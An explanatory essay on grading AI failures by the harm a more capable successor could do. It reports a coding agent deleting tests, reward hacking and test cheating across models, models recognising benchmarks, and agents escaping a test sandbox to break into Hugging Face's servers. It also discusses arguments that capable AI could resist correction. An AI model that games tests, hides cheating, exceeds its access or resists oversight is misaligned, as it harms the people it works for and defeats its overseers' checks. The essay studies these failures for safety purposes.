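# Grading AI failures by what more capable systems would do with the same flaw

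## What it means to grade a failure by its future consequences

People who track AI failures usually grade each one by severity so that the worst get attention first. Most scales rank a failure by the harm it did. Some AI safety researchers would rather rank it by what a more capable or more autonomous system would do with the same fault. Others object that this lets any glitch be graded as a catastrophe, and that the resulting alarms exhaust the people who have to respond. The two sides disagree most about failures that did almost no harm.

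Massively Parallel Procrastination's *That time it tried to delete all my tests* (2026) is a software developer's account of one such failure from autumn 2025. The developer was using Anthropic's model Claude as a coding agent, a program that edits files and runs commands by itself. The agent first removed a single check from a file of tests, which are small programs that confirm the main program still works. The next day it deleted a whole test file from an active project. The day after that, the developer stopped it just before it ran a command to erase everything with "test" in its name.

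The developer then asked five parallel sessions of the agent what was going on, and four gave nearly the same answer. They said the standing instructions made the agent responsible for every test and treated one failing test as close to failure of the whole project, and deleted tests couldn't fail. A model's explanation of its own conduct is weak evidence, and the developer was paraphrasing from memory. But adding a line to the instructions that ranked lost test coverage as worse than a failing test ended the deletions.

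Suppose the case had been slightly worse, and the developer had told the agent beforehand to leave the tests alone. Judged by the harm done, deleting that one file still deserves the lowest severity grade, because only perhaps an hour's work was lost. Now suppose a later system has the same habit and runs a bank's payment records, with permission to change live data and nobody reading each command. If it deleted an alarm on the payments database, the warning would disappear and the fault would remain, much as when the agent deleted a failing test. Someone thinking of that later system might grade the loss of the test file as serious.

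A *present-harm grade* is based on the harm a failure actually caused, while a *forward-looking grade* is based on the harm the same flaw could cause in a successor. A failure is a single event, and the *flaw* is its underlying cause. A *successor* is a later AI system built by similar methods, with more ability, more permissions or both.

### Grading by the harm done

The MIT AI Incident Tracker is a present-harm scale in daily use. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, it covers 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that depends on voluntary reports. The initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* sets out 13 categories of harm (physical, financial, privacy and so on), each with five levels: Negligible, Minor, Substantial, Severe and Catastrophic.

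MIT FutureTech, a research group that asked experts to make forecasts using a ten-category version of the scale, attached figures to the levels. Property damage under $10,000 is Negligible, up to $1 million Minor, up to $100 million Substantial and up to $10 billion Severe. Catastrophic begins at $100 billion, which leaves damage between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level. For physical harm, the first death makes an event Substantial, and Catastrophic means more than a million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence. The deleted test file is Negligible on any of these measures. In the tracker, Negligible also covers incidents with no reported harm of the type being rated, so the deletion gets the same rating as those incidents.

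*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool Mylius built that calls a language model twice for each incident. The first call summarises the reports and lists the harms. The second rates how severe those harms were, using only the structured list, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings. This is sensible for a record of past harm, but it also leaves out anything the reporters thought the event might lead to. In Mylius's spot checks, the tool's rating differed from a human's by one or two levels for about 20% of incidents, which is a lot on a five-level scale. The MIT initiative now reports that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other.

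The tracker covers slightly more than the immediate damage. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses its data from June 2026, when it held 1,498 incidents and each harm category had separate ratings for direct harm, secondary harm, and harm that the rater infers from the description. But all three ratings concern only what the system did in that incident.

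A practical weakness of scales of this kind is that most events get low grades. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) applied severity weights to incidents with autonomous vehicles and found 96% of them Negligible or Minor and only three Substantial, so the weights did little to distinguish one incident from another. The advantage of a present-harm grade is that the evidence for it already exists, so two people who disagree can check what broke.

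The AI Incident Database lists possible future harms separately from incidents. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system plays a part, and an *issue* as an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". Their example of an issue is the finding that small changes to a street sign can fool image-recognition software, a weakness nobody had yet exploited. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* makes much the same distinction between "AI incidents" and "AI hazards". Under this scheme, the deleted test file could be recorded as an incident if someone alleged harm, and the worry about agents on payment systems could be recorded as an issue, but neither entry would change the other's grade.

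### The same system with worse luck

A *near-miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The wildcard command on the third day was one, though it put only a single project at risk. If the developer had looked away for a moment, it would have deleted every test. To grade a near-miss, a grader considers the system with the abilities and permissions it actually had, and asks how bad the harm could have been and how close it came to happening.

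Aviation has a detailed method for this. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) requires authorities to score an event by its risk rather than its actual outcome. The score combines a letter for the worst likely accident with a digit from 0 to 9 for the strength of the barriers that remained between the event and that accident. The highest letter, X, covers a mid-air collision that could kill more than 100 people. Each barrier has a fixed weight.

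Suppose two full airliners converge and a warning system makes one crew climb in good time. The warning has a weight of 3. If it fails, the crew may still recover late, which adds 1, and some last protections, among which the regulation counts providence, add another 1. The sum of 5 converts to a digit of 3, so the event scores X3, an elevated risk. If the warning had failed and the crew had swerved at the last moment, nobody would have been hurt either, but the sum would be 2 and the score X1, a high risk with a numerical value a hundred times greater.

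The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies the same idea using probabilities. Under its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, staff calculate the chance that an event at a reactor would lead to core damage. Broadly, they call the event a "precursor" if that chance is at least one in a million, and a "significant precursor" if it is at least one in a thousand.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for monitoring near-misses in AI. Some definitions of an incident do include them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), for example, counts any event that caused or could have caused harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) used a trial framework to grade both the actual and the potential harm of a security breach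 at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers had got into an exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. On a five-level scale, the paper rated the harm done at 2 to 3 and the harm an attacker could have done at 4 to 5.

### A different system

Grading a failure by its future consequences means imagining a different system. This is a much bigger step than imagining worse luck with the same one, because nobody can inspect the successor. An aviation analyst counts barriers on an aircraft that exists, but someone grading the test file this way has to predict whether the later agent will still have the habit, what it will have access to, and who will be watching it.

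More access can make the same flaw more harmful, even with no gain in ability. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. The deletions happened most often when users had given the coding agent full access and run it without a sandbox, which limits what a program can touch. The model tried to create a temporary home directory by redefining the setting that names the user's home directory, but it deleted the real one by mistake. In a sandbox, the same error could have destroyed far less.

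The word *precursor* also means something different in the debate over AI than it does in nuclear regulation. The nuclear regulator grades a precursor by how likely core damage was at the same plant, given the event. In the AI debate, a precursor is an earlier, milder failure with the same cause as a later, worse one, which may happen in a system that nobody has built yet. The nuclear staff compute their probability from a model of the plant, but no comparable model exists for the step from one generation of AI systems to the next.

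### The argument in premises

Laid out in order, the case for forward-looking grades is short.

1. The failure has an underlying flaw.
2. The flaw will persist in successors.
3. Successors can do more harm with it.
4. Fixing the flaw early is cheaper than fixing it late.
5. Therefore people should grade the failure by the later harm.

The first premise holds only if the failure reflects a *disposition*, a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. A *one-off error*, by contrast, does not reliably recur when someone repeats the situation or changes it slightly. The test deletions look more like a disposition, since they happened on three consecutive days and got bigger each time. But a single line of instructions stopped them, so the tendency may have depended heavily on one developer's wording.

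In *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes several ways a model's behaviour can persist in its successors. Most directly, developers train new models partly on the output of old ones, and some experimental evidence suggests that tendencies are passed on this way even when the output is filtered. Forethought expects some behaviours to persist more than others. A well-defined behaviour that people easily notice is probably not hard to train away, but broad attitudes and goals could be much harder to change. Deleting tests is very noticeable, so that specific habit may well disappear while a more general tendency to remove bad news survives. The grade depends heavily on which of the two counts as the flaw.

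*Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives three reasons for the third premise. More capable systems are more likely to become badly misaligned, meaning that they deceive and work against their developers. People will use them more, with wider permissions and less checking, because that is productive. And they are better able to cause trouble once something has gone wrong. The post also gives one author's guesses at how steeply the risk rises, which it calls very uncertain. If developers take no special precautions, systems that triple the speed of AI research carry a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover. At ten times the speed the figure is nearer 5%, and with full automation of the research it is about 25%. These guesses show why someone who holds this view cares so little about the harm done today,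 since they place nearly all the risk in more capable systems.

The fourth premise has the least support of the four. The single line that ended the test deletions took little effort to add, but it was in one developer's instruction file. It fixed the symptom there without changing the model, so a successor would not benefit from it. Removing a flaw from the model means changing how a company trains it, and nobody in this case estimated how much effort that would take.

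Together, the four premises support fixing the flaw soon, but they support a high grade only if grades are meant to direct effort. Someone who grades failures to compensate victims, or to measure how much damage AI did last year, can accept all four premises and still want to grade them by present harm.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) applies the argument to everyday failures. It reports that current models oversell their work, claim to have finished when they have not, and often cheat on very hard tasks without making it clear. The post does not attribute this to coherent hostile goals or deliberate sabotage, but still judges that the problem "would ultimately be existentially catastrophic if not solved". The author thinks the exact behaviour is about 70% likely to be greatly reduced within a year, and about 45% likely to be virtually gone. This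 is consistent with the warning because the author expects similar misalignment to persist on tasks that are very hard to check, where poor work can pass for good.

### Dung's version

The philosopher Leonard Dung gives a fuller version of the inference from present failures to future risk in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (2023). He calls a system aligned if it tries to do what its designers want, and looks at two systems that did not. One is ChatGPT in early 2023, which confidently stated falsehoods and made offensive remarks. The other is an agent that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game, which circled for points instead of finishing the race. The agent's behavior is an example of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a task in a way the designers did not intend.

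Dung first has to show that these cases were not simply incompetence, since a chess program that plays badly has the right goal but lacks the skill to achieve it. He offers three signs that the systems did not lack ability. The wanted behaviour was no harder than what the system already did; for example, sailing round the course is easier than finding the exact loop that scores more points. Less capable systems sometimes behave better because they cannot find the exploit. With language models, a small change of prompt can bring out the right answer, which means the model already had the knowledge. These signs would work equally well for separating flaws from errors in an incident report.

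From the two cases he draws five features of misalignment:

- It is hard to predict and sometimes hard to detect.
- It is hard to remedy, even where the company has strong commercial reasons to do so.
- It does not depend on one method of training.
- It tends to make a system less useful.
- Some degree of it is the default result of machine learning, and developers remove it, if at all, by long trial and error.

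Most of these points bear on the second premise. If misalignment is the default and appears under every training method tried so far, a new generation of systems will probably have some of it. Dung acknowledges that the point about usefulness counts against the premise, because companies have less reason to deploy a system that does not do what they want. He also concedes that more ability can fix some failures, because a better model may generalise more reliably from the human feedback it got in training.

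He nevertheless expects the risk to grow with capability. As output becomes more sophisticated, people find it harder to tell whether the system is pursuing the intended goal. A model that writes better science than its examiners could be inventing some of it. A more capable system is also better at reward hacking. Many real-world aims, such as winning a war while respecting human rights, are hard to measure, so developers use stand-in measures, which a reward hacker exploits.

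Dung sees new kinds of danger once AI systems pass some level of ability. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and keeps that goal, so a very capable system would have a reason to resist correction. The result could be *loss of control*, in which people cannot reliably stop or correct an AI system. A system that understood its own position might also behave well until it no longer had to. Developers now fix misalignment by trial and error, which would then be too dangerous. This is the best support given for the fourth premise, because a late fix might be impossible with any amount of effort.

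Two systems are little evidence for five general features, and Dung admits that further cases may change the list. He concludes only that if developers build such systems in the next decades, aligning them might be very difficult. He also doesn't grade individual incidents. Even if a kind of failure points to a serious risk, we would still need numbers to justify giving a particular failure a serious grade.

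### A working formula

A simple product will do for a start:

*expected future harm = chance the flaw persists × chance the successor has the ability and permissions to do serious harm with it × chance safeguards fail × size of the harm*

Each chance is conditional on the previous event happening. The second, for example, is the chance that a successor is able and permitted to do serious harm, given that it still has the flaw.

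The deleted test file can serve as an example, with figures chosen only to show the arithmetic. Suppose the flaw has a 20% chance of persisting, the successor has a 50% chance of having the ability and the access, safeguards have a 10% chance of failing, and the damage would be $100 million if everything went wrong. The failure cost nothing today, but the expected future damage is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × $100 million = $1 million.

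Grading a failure by its later harm can mean two things. It can mean grading by the worst case, here $100 million, which is the line between Substantial and Severe in MIT FutureTech's figures. It can also mean grading by the expected harm, here $1 million, which is the line between Minor and Substantial. The objection that every glitch becomes a catastrophe is strongest against the worst-case reading, because that reading leaves out the three chances.

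The product is very sensitive to its inputs. Halving each of the three chances lowers the answer to $125,000, and doubling them raises it to $8 million. Disagreements that would be hard to settle can therefore produce a 64-fold spread, and forecasters who look at a single incident can differ by far more than a factor of two. The formula also treats a flaw as either present or absent, while Redwood Research expects misalignment to get worse with capability, and it omits the number of copies of the successor that will be running.

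Forward-looking grades can also go wrong by counting the same flaw more than once. The $1 million is the expected future harm from the flaw, however many incidents it causes. If a thousand developers lose a test file to the same habit, the expected future harm is still $1 million, not $1 billion, though the repetition is a reason to raise the estimated chance that the habit is real. McGregor and colleagues call an incident a *variant* if it has the same causes, the same systems and similar harms as a known one. Without grouping incidents in some such way, forward-looking grades are prone to *inflation*, rising above what the evidence supports. Present-harm grades risk the opposite, *deflation*, when a real flaw has by luck caused little harm so far.

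### Where the objections fall

Critics of the argument dispute different premises. Some deny the first premise for a given case, holding that the failure was a one-off error with no disposition behind it. Others dispute the second, arguing that developers find such flaws and train them out, and that earlier warnings about AI have not come true. Those who reject the third think companies will keep successors on narrow permissions and behind working safeguards, which would make the second and third chances in the formula small. Critics of the fourth can argue that a later fix may take less work, because by then the tools will be better and the flaw easier to see.

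Other critics grant all four premises but dispute the conclusion. One objection is that the numbers are too uncertain to support a grade. Another is *alarm fatigue*, the loss of attention to warnings after many false or trivial ones. These critics argue that a scale that marks small failures as serious defeats its own purpose. A third objection concerns *warning shots*, failures that do limited harm but show, or are taken to show, that far worse is possible. A high grade is useful only if somebody acts on it, and a warning shot may change very little about what companies and governments do.

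## Reward hacking from a boat-racing game to coding agents, 2016 to 2026

The case for forward-looking grades depends on the assumption that a flaw will persist in later systems and do more harm there. Reward hacking is a good test of this assumption because researchers have found it in successive generations of AI systems since 2016. The boat-racing agent that Dung used as an example is the best-known early case.

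### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but players earn points for hitting targets along the route, and none directly for progress round the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the aim closely enough. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

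Circling the lagoon was the best strategy under the rewards OpenAI had set. Google DeepMind (2020) explained that rewards for intermediate steps can change which strategy earns the most, as they did in this game. A more capable learner would probably have found that strategy sooner.

OpenAI called the boat's behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a game, but treated it as a sign of a general difficulty. The company warned that rewarding an easily measured stand-in for the real aim sometimes leads to dangerous actions. That judgement was forward-looking, but nobody expressed it as a grade. The AI Incident Database lists the boat incident, which could only be rated Negligible on a scale of present harm.

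Six months before the boat post, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed reward hacking among five research problems about accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. It classed reward hacking as a problem of wrong objectives, separate from problems that arise while a system is still learning. This classification implies that a more capable learner won't correct a faulty objective, and may well be better at exploiting it.

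### Testing the prediction in simulation

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested that prediction in four simulated environments: highway traffic, the response to a COVID epidemic, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each environment they defined a true reward, which was what a designer would want, and one or more proxy rewards that were wrong in a plausible way. Of the nine proxies, some gave the right aims the wrong weights, some measured the right concept by the wrong quantity, and some measured it in only part of the area that mattered. The researchers trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward.

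They varied capability mainly through model size, changing the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As a check, they also tried longer training, finer control over actions and more accurate observations.

As models grew larger, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those it fell suddenly at a particular size, which the researchers called a phase transition. In one traffic task, the designer wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller models learned to merge their cars from a ramp onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger models stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Average speed rose because the cars on the highway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, but the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

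On the insulin task, the failure grew gradually with model size. Larger models lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but they used so much more insulin that treatment cost more overall, even counting the $1,350 saved on each avoided emergency visit.

For the other four proxies, larger models did not lower the true reward. In one Riverraid task, the proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and also earned more of the true reward. In another Riverraid task, size made no difference, but longer training eventually lowered the true reward. Extra capability made things worse in most of the tasks, and whether it did depended on how the proxy differed from the real aim. This was hard to predict because the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most cases.

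The sudden drops partly support the forward-looking argument by showing that a well-behaved system can have a badly behaved successor, but they also expose a gap in it. The smaller traffic models merged their cars properly, so there was no failure to grade. A grader who waits for a mild early version of the problem may never see one. Pan and colleagues tried automatic detectors that compared each agent with a trusted smaller one, and every detector did little better than chance on at least one task.

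These were small networks in simulators, and the researchers deliberately gave them flawed rewards. The study therefore shows what more capable systems can do with a flawed reward, but not how common the problem is in practice. Its forecast that reward hacking would become more pronounced was also conditional on nobody taking countermeasures.

### Coding agents that ignored the instruction

The boat agent had no instructions to break. Language models that write code take their tasks in words, and they can read a request not to cheat. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, reported in June 2025 that such requests did little. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the research organisation MIRI, reprints METR's figures for one task under five wordings:

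| What the prompt added | Reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original wording) | 80% |
| A request to solve the task only in ways its designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| A statement that the result would help Alzheimer's research, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a participant's attempt to reproduce METR's finding for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Asked to optimise the training of a model, o3 cheated in all ten runs. Telling it explicitly to do the training and not to copy a reference model made no difference. Adding one line that threatened disqualification reduced the count to three in ten. Ten runs is a small sample, but a drop that large is unlikely to be chance.

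In both the boat race and the coding tasks, developers trained a system on a stand-in for what they wanted. OpenAI could have stopped the boat from circling by changing how the game awarded points. But by the time someone gives o3 a coding task, its training is over and the tendency to cheat is already part of the model. That tendency is therefore a better candidate for a disposition than anything the boat did.

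*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating with coding tasks altered so that no honest solution exists. Any model that passes must have cheated, so researchers don't have to judge what counts as cheating. Frontier models cheated frequently, and stronger models generally cheated more, though Rogero notes that Claude models were an exception to this trend. The method gives clear counts, but only for tasks where honesty guarantees failure, and most real tasks have an honest solution.

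*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 frontier models multi-step tasks that they could solve properly but that also offered natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Simple changes that closed off the shortcuts cut the rate of cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a starting rate of about 6.5%. But models that hardly ever cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder variants. This suggests that developers' training suppresses cheating only when the model can solve the task honestly.

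*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises with three different sets of instructions, and audited all 1,518 transcripts. Without any warning, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, leaving only 26.1% of the exercises solved honestly. The strictest instructions, which listed the prohibited behaviours and threatened automatic failure, lowered the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more after a warning. Under the warnings, cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the systems that ran the test.

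An earlier review by NIST, the US standards agency, had found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises. Part of the gap arises because this figure is a share of all logs, while the other is a share of passes. NIST was reviewing logs that had been collected for other purposes, and it warned that its tool could have missed cases.

### The Gray Swan tracker

The security company Gray Swan published its own measurements in December 2026, and several of the newest models had very low rates of cheating. Someone looking at the earlier figures in mid-2026 might have expected the next models to cheat at least as often as their predecessors. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models on this test and gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports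 further rates and some of the method.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

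The scenarios come from 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. It counts three kinds of behavior as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. This is similar to the case of the deleted test file, except that the file belonged to someone else's work.

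Cawley (2026) covered the results under the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, which is more or less the forward-looking argument. The results do not fit a simple version of that argument well. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable models on sale, yet they cheat far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The cheating rate of Anthropic's models fell from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5.

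The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the ranking among the best models means little, but error can't plausibly explain the gap between 4% and 50%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops developers from training on them but makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a scenario is fair. The company pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

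A low score may also mean that a model has recognised the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) offers some evidence of this from a small experiment with a honeypot, a task with a deliberately obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if a model can also recognise a benchmark without being told, its measured rate of cheating will be lower than its rate in ordinary use. On peralice's own set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, whereas their results on Gray Swan's test were indistinguishable.

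Some of the remaining disagreement is over what counts as cheating. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, gave an Astra model from OpenAI a chess game and told it that the game tested its own ability. The model secretly used a chess program in all 20 runs, winning 19 and drawing one. Hoang then added a definition of "own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, and the model never used the chess program in five further runs. A grader could attribute the original 20 runs to dishonesty or to an unclear rule, and would expect very different behavior from a successor in each case.

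### How often, how elaborate and how harmful

People who cite reward hacking as evidence of future danger often say it is "getting worse" as models improve. That can refer to how often models cheat, how elaborate the cheating is, or how much harm it does, and the three have not followed the same trend.

How often models cheat has no steady relationship with capability. Rogero's review found the evidence divided. A report from Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that more capable models generally cheat more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* found the same pattern with Claude as the exception, and a test called SpecBench found the opposite. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of cheating in its cybersecurity tests. Every model tried to cheat some of the time, but the rate showed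 no clear trend with capability. AISI attributed the differences largely to how developers had trained each model.

Other evidence points to training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which uses another name for much the same behaviour, found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raises the rate, and that Grok 4 had the highest rates and Claude models the lowest. Rogero describes a joint experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which a person's instructions to o3 conflicted with what the grading program would reward. The model favoured the grader, and did so more as training went on. Training can evidently lower the rate too. In June 2026 METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had run on the same set of tasks. Five months later OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models had some of the lowest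 rates on Gray Swan's test. The two tests are too different to measure the fall, but a change that large in five months is hard to explain by capability alone.

The same model can also cheat at different rates in different settings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. On a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had not. A developer could therefore find a low rate of cheating when testing a model alone and a much higher one after deploying it in a team.

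The sources agree that reward hacking has become more sophisticated as AI systems have become more capable. The boat agent found its loop by trial and error. In March 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then looked for the answers online and decoded them. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times. GPT-5.6 Sol put code in its intermediate submissions to expose a hidden set of tests. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, apparently to look for answers. Rogero observes that when developers block one exploit, agents often switch to a more elaborate one.

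There is no common scale for sophistication, and people publish the most striking cases. The trend is also partly true by definition, since no model can decode an answer key until it has the skill. The trend still matters for safety because elaborate cheating is harder to catch. AISI found that models often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning and, when asked afterwards, called it wrong less than half the time.

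Harm depends mostly on what the system can reach. Cheating on a benchmark usually spoils only the measurement, though that can be serious if a company relies on it to decide whether a model is safe. In one AISI test, a setup mistake had made the task impossible, and the model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI says the same attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

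In everyday use, most reported harm is small. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents and used a language model to label them. The model rated 40.7% as causing no real damage, 38.1% as causing a recoverable loss, 17.1% as having a real cost to put right, and 3.4% as causing irreversible or critical harm. Nobody verified the complaints, and people seldom post about an agent that behaved well. Only 6.0% were labelled as reward hacking, so the severity figures mostly describe other kinds of misbehaviour.

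Even so, the worst case has become more serious, from a boat going in circles to a break-in at another company. AISI points out that the consequences of cheating could get worse even at a constant rate, because more capable models may find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect. To reduce total harm, the rate has to fall faster than use and potential damage grow. If GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% cheating rate held in ordinary work, the agent would still cheat in 8,000 of every million runs. Whether any of those runs did serious harm would depend on the permissions users had given the agent.

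## The Hugging Face intrusion and the signs that came before it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to beat a cybersecurity benchmark. The case is a good test of forward-looking grades because OpenAI has since published much of what its staff saw beforehand and how they responded. A similar but far smaller event had also happened 22 months earlier, in a test of an older model.

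The benchmark, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. An agent proves its success by retrieving a hidden string of text called a flag. OpenAI ran these tests without many of its usual safeguards to find out the most the models could do. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that the agents had no direct internet access but found a way to reach it through an internal service that supplied them with software packages. Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Most of the damage came from agents running on an unreleased research model of similar size, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

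### A broken test in 2024

OpenAI's *o1 system card*, a safety document from September 2024, describes the earlier event. A version of the model o1-preview was attempting a hacking exercise that required it to break into another program and retrieve a flag. The program had failed to start because of a bug in OpenAI's test setup. The model searched the test network and found that another mistake let it reach the controls of the machine running the exercise. It briefly tried to repair the broken program. When that failed, it used the controls to start a new copy that printed the flag.

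OpenAI gave this event no severity grade. It called the behaviour "benign" and within the range of troubleshooting it expected from models, but wrote in the same sentence that the example showed "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as access or computing power. Here the model could not reach its goal in the intended way, so it acquired access that nobody had meant to give it.

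"Benign" works as a grade of present harm, because nothing broke and OpenAI said the security of its test infrastructure did not depend on the barrier involved. "Power seeking" describes what could matter in a stronger system. OpenAI did not say how to weigh the two, and the follow-up it described was more tests of planning ability. Its card also rated o1-preview's cybersecurity risk as Low, but that rating covered the model's ability, which was modest. With 12 attempts at each exercise, the model completed 26.7% of high-school-level exercises, none at university level and 2.5% at professional level, so it was unlikely to do much damage by looking for another way in.

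The card did contain one piece of forward-looking advice, from Apollo Research, which had tested the model for OpenAI. Apollo recommended monitoring models' written reasoning for signs of scheming when they work as agents in high-stakes settings, partly so that the monitoring would be ready for more capable models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), by July 2026 the company was monitoring the reasoning in many of its main training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but it was not monitoring the evaluations that led to the break-in.

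### The signs from May to July 2026

The 2026 signs began during training. On May 8, an agent was given a spreadsheet task that required files it could not reach without the internet. It tried to reach them through the package service and failed. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. Four days later, an agent with a similar problem left a note on the service asking other agents for a missing file, though it reasoned that a reply was unlikely.

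| Date | Sign | Response at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | First note from one agent to others | None reported |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the notes as a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | None reported |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
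| July 5 | After a crash, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the package service | OpenAI opened a security incident, then rebuilt the service; cyber evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool raised an alert about unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs |

The table leaves out an event on May 13, two months before the break-in, that looks striking now. An agent searching for a missing file used a Hugging Face user's credential that somebody had already exposed on the internet. The event might not have been graded at all, but on a present-harm scale it would have been Negligible.

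The June 27 decision is the hardest to defend. The responders had traced the alert to an ExploitGym run and understood that agents were using the package service as a message board and a route through the network. They apparently did not know that agents had gained administrator control of it the day before. OpenAI has not explained the advice to let the run continue. One possible reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so signs of hacking may not have seemed unusual. Nobody outside OpenAI had reported any harm, so grading the incident by present harm would also have supported the decision.

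A grader could have rated that alert as serious without predicting anything about a successor, because the research model behind most of the July intrusion was already active on the package service in June. The grader would only have needed to count the remaining barriers, as aviation analysts do for a near-miss. Agents had been reaching the internet since late May, so very few barriers were left. This part of the case therefore supports grading near-misses properly more than it supports forward-looking grades.

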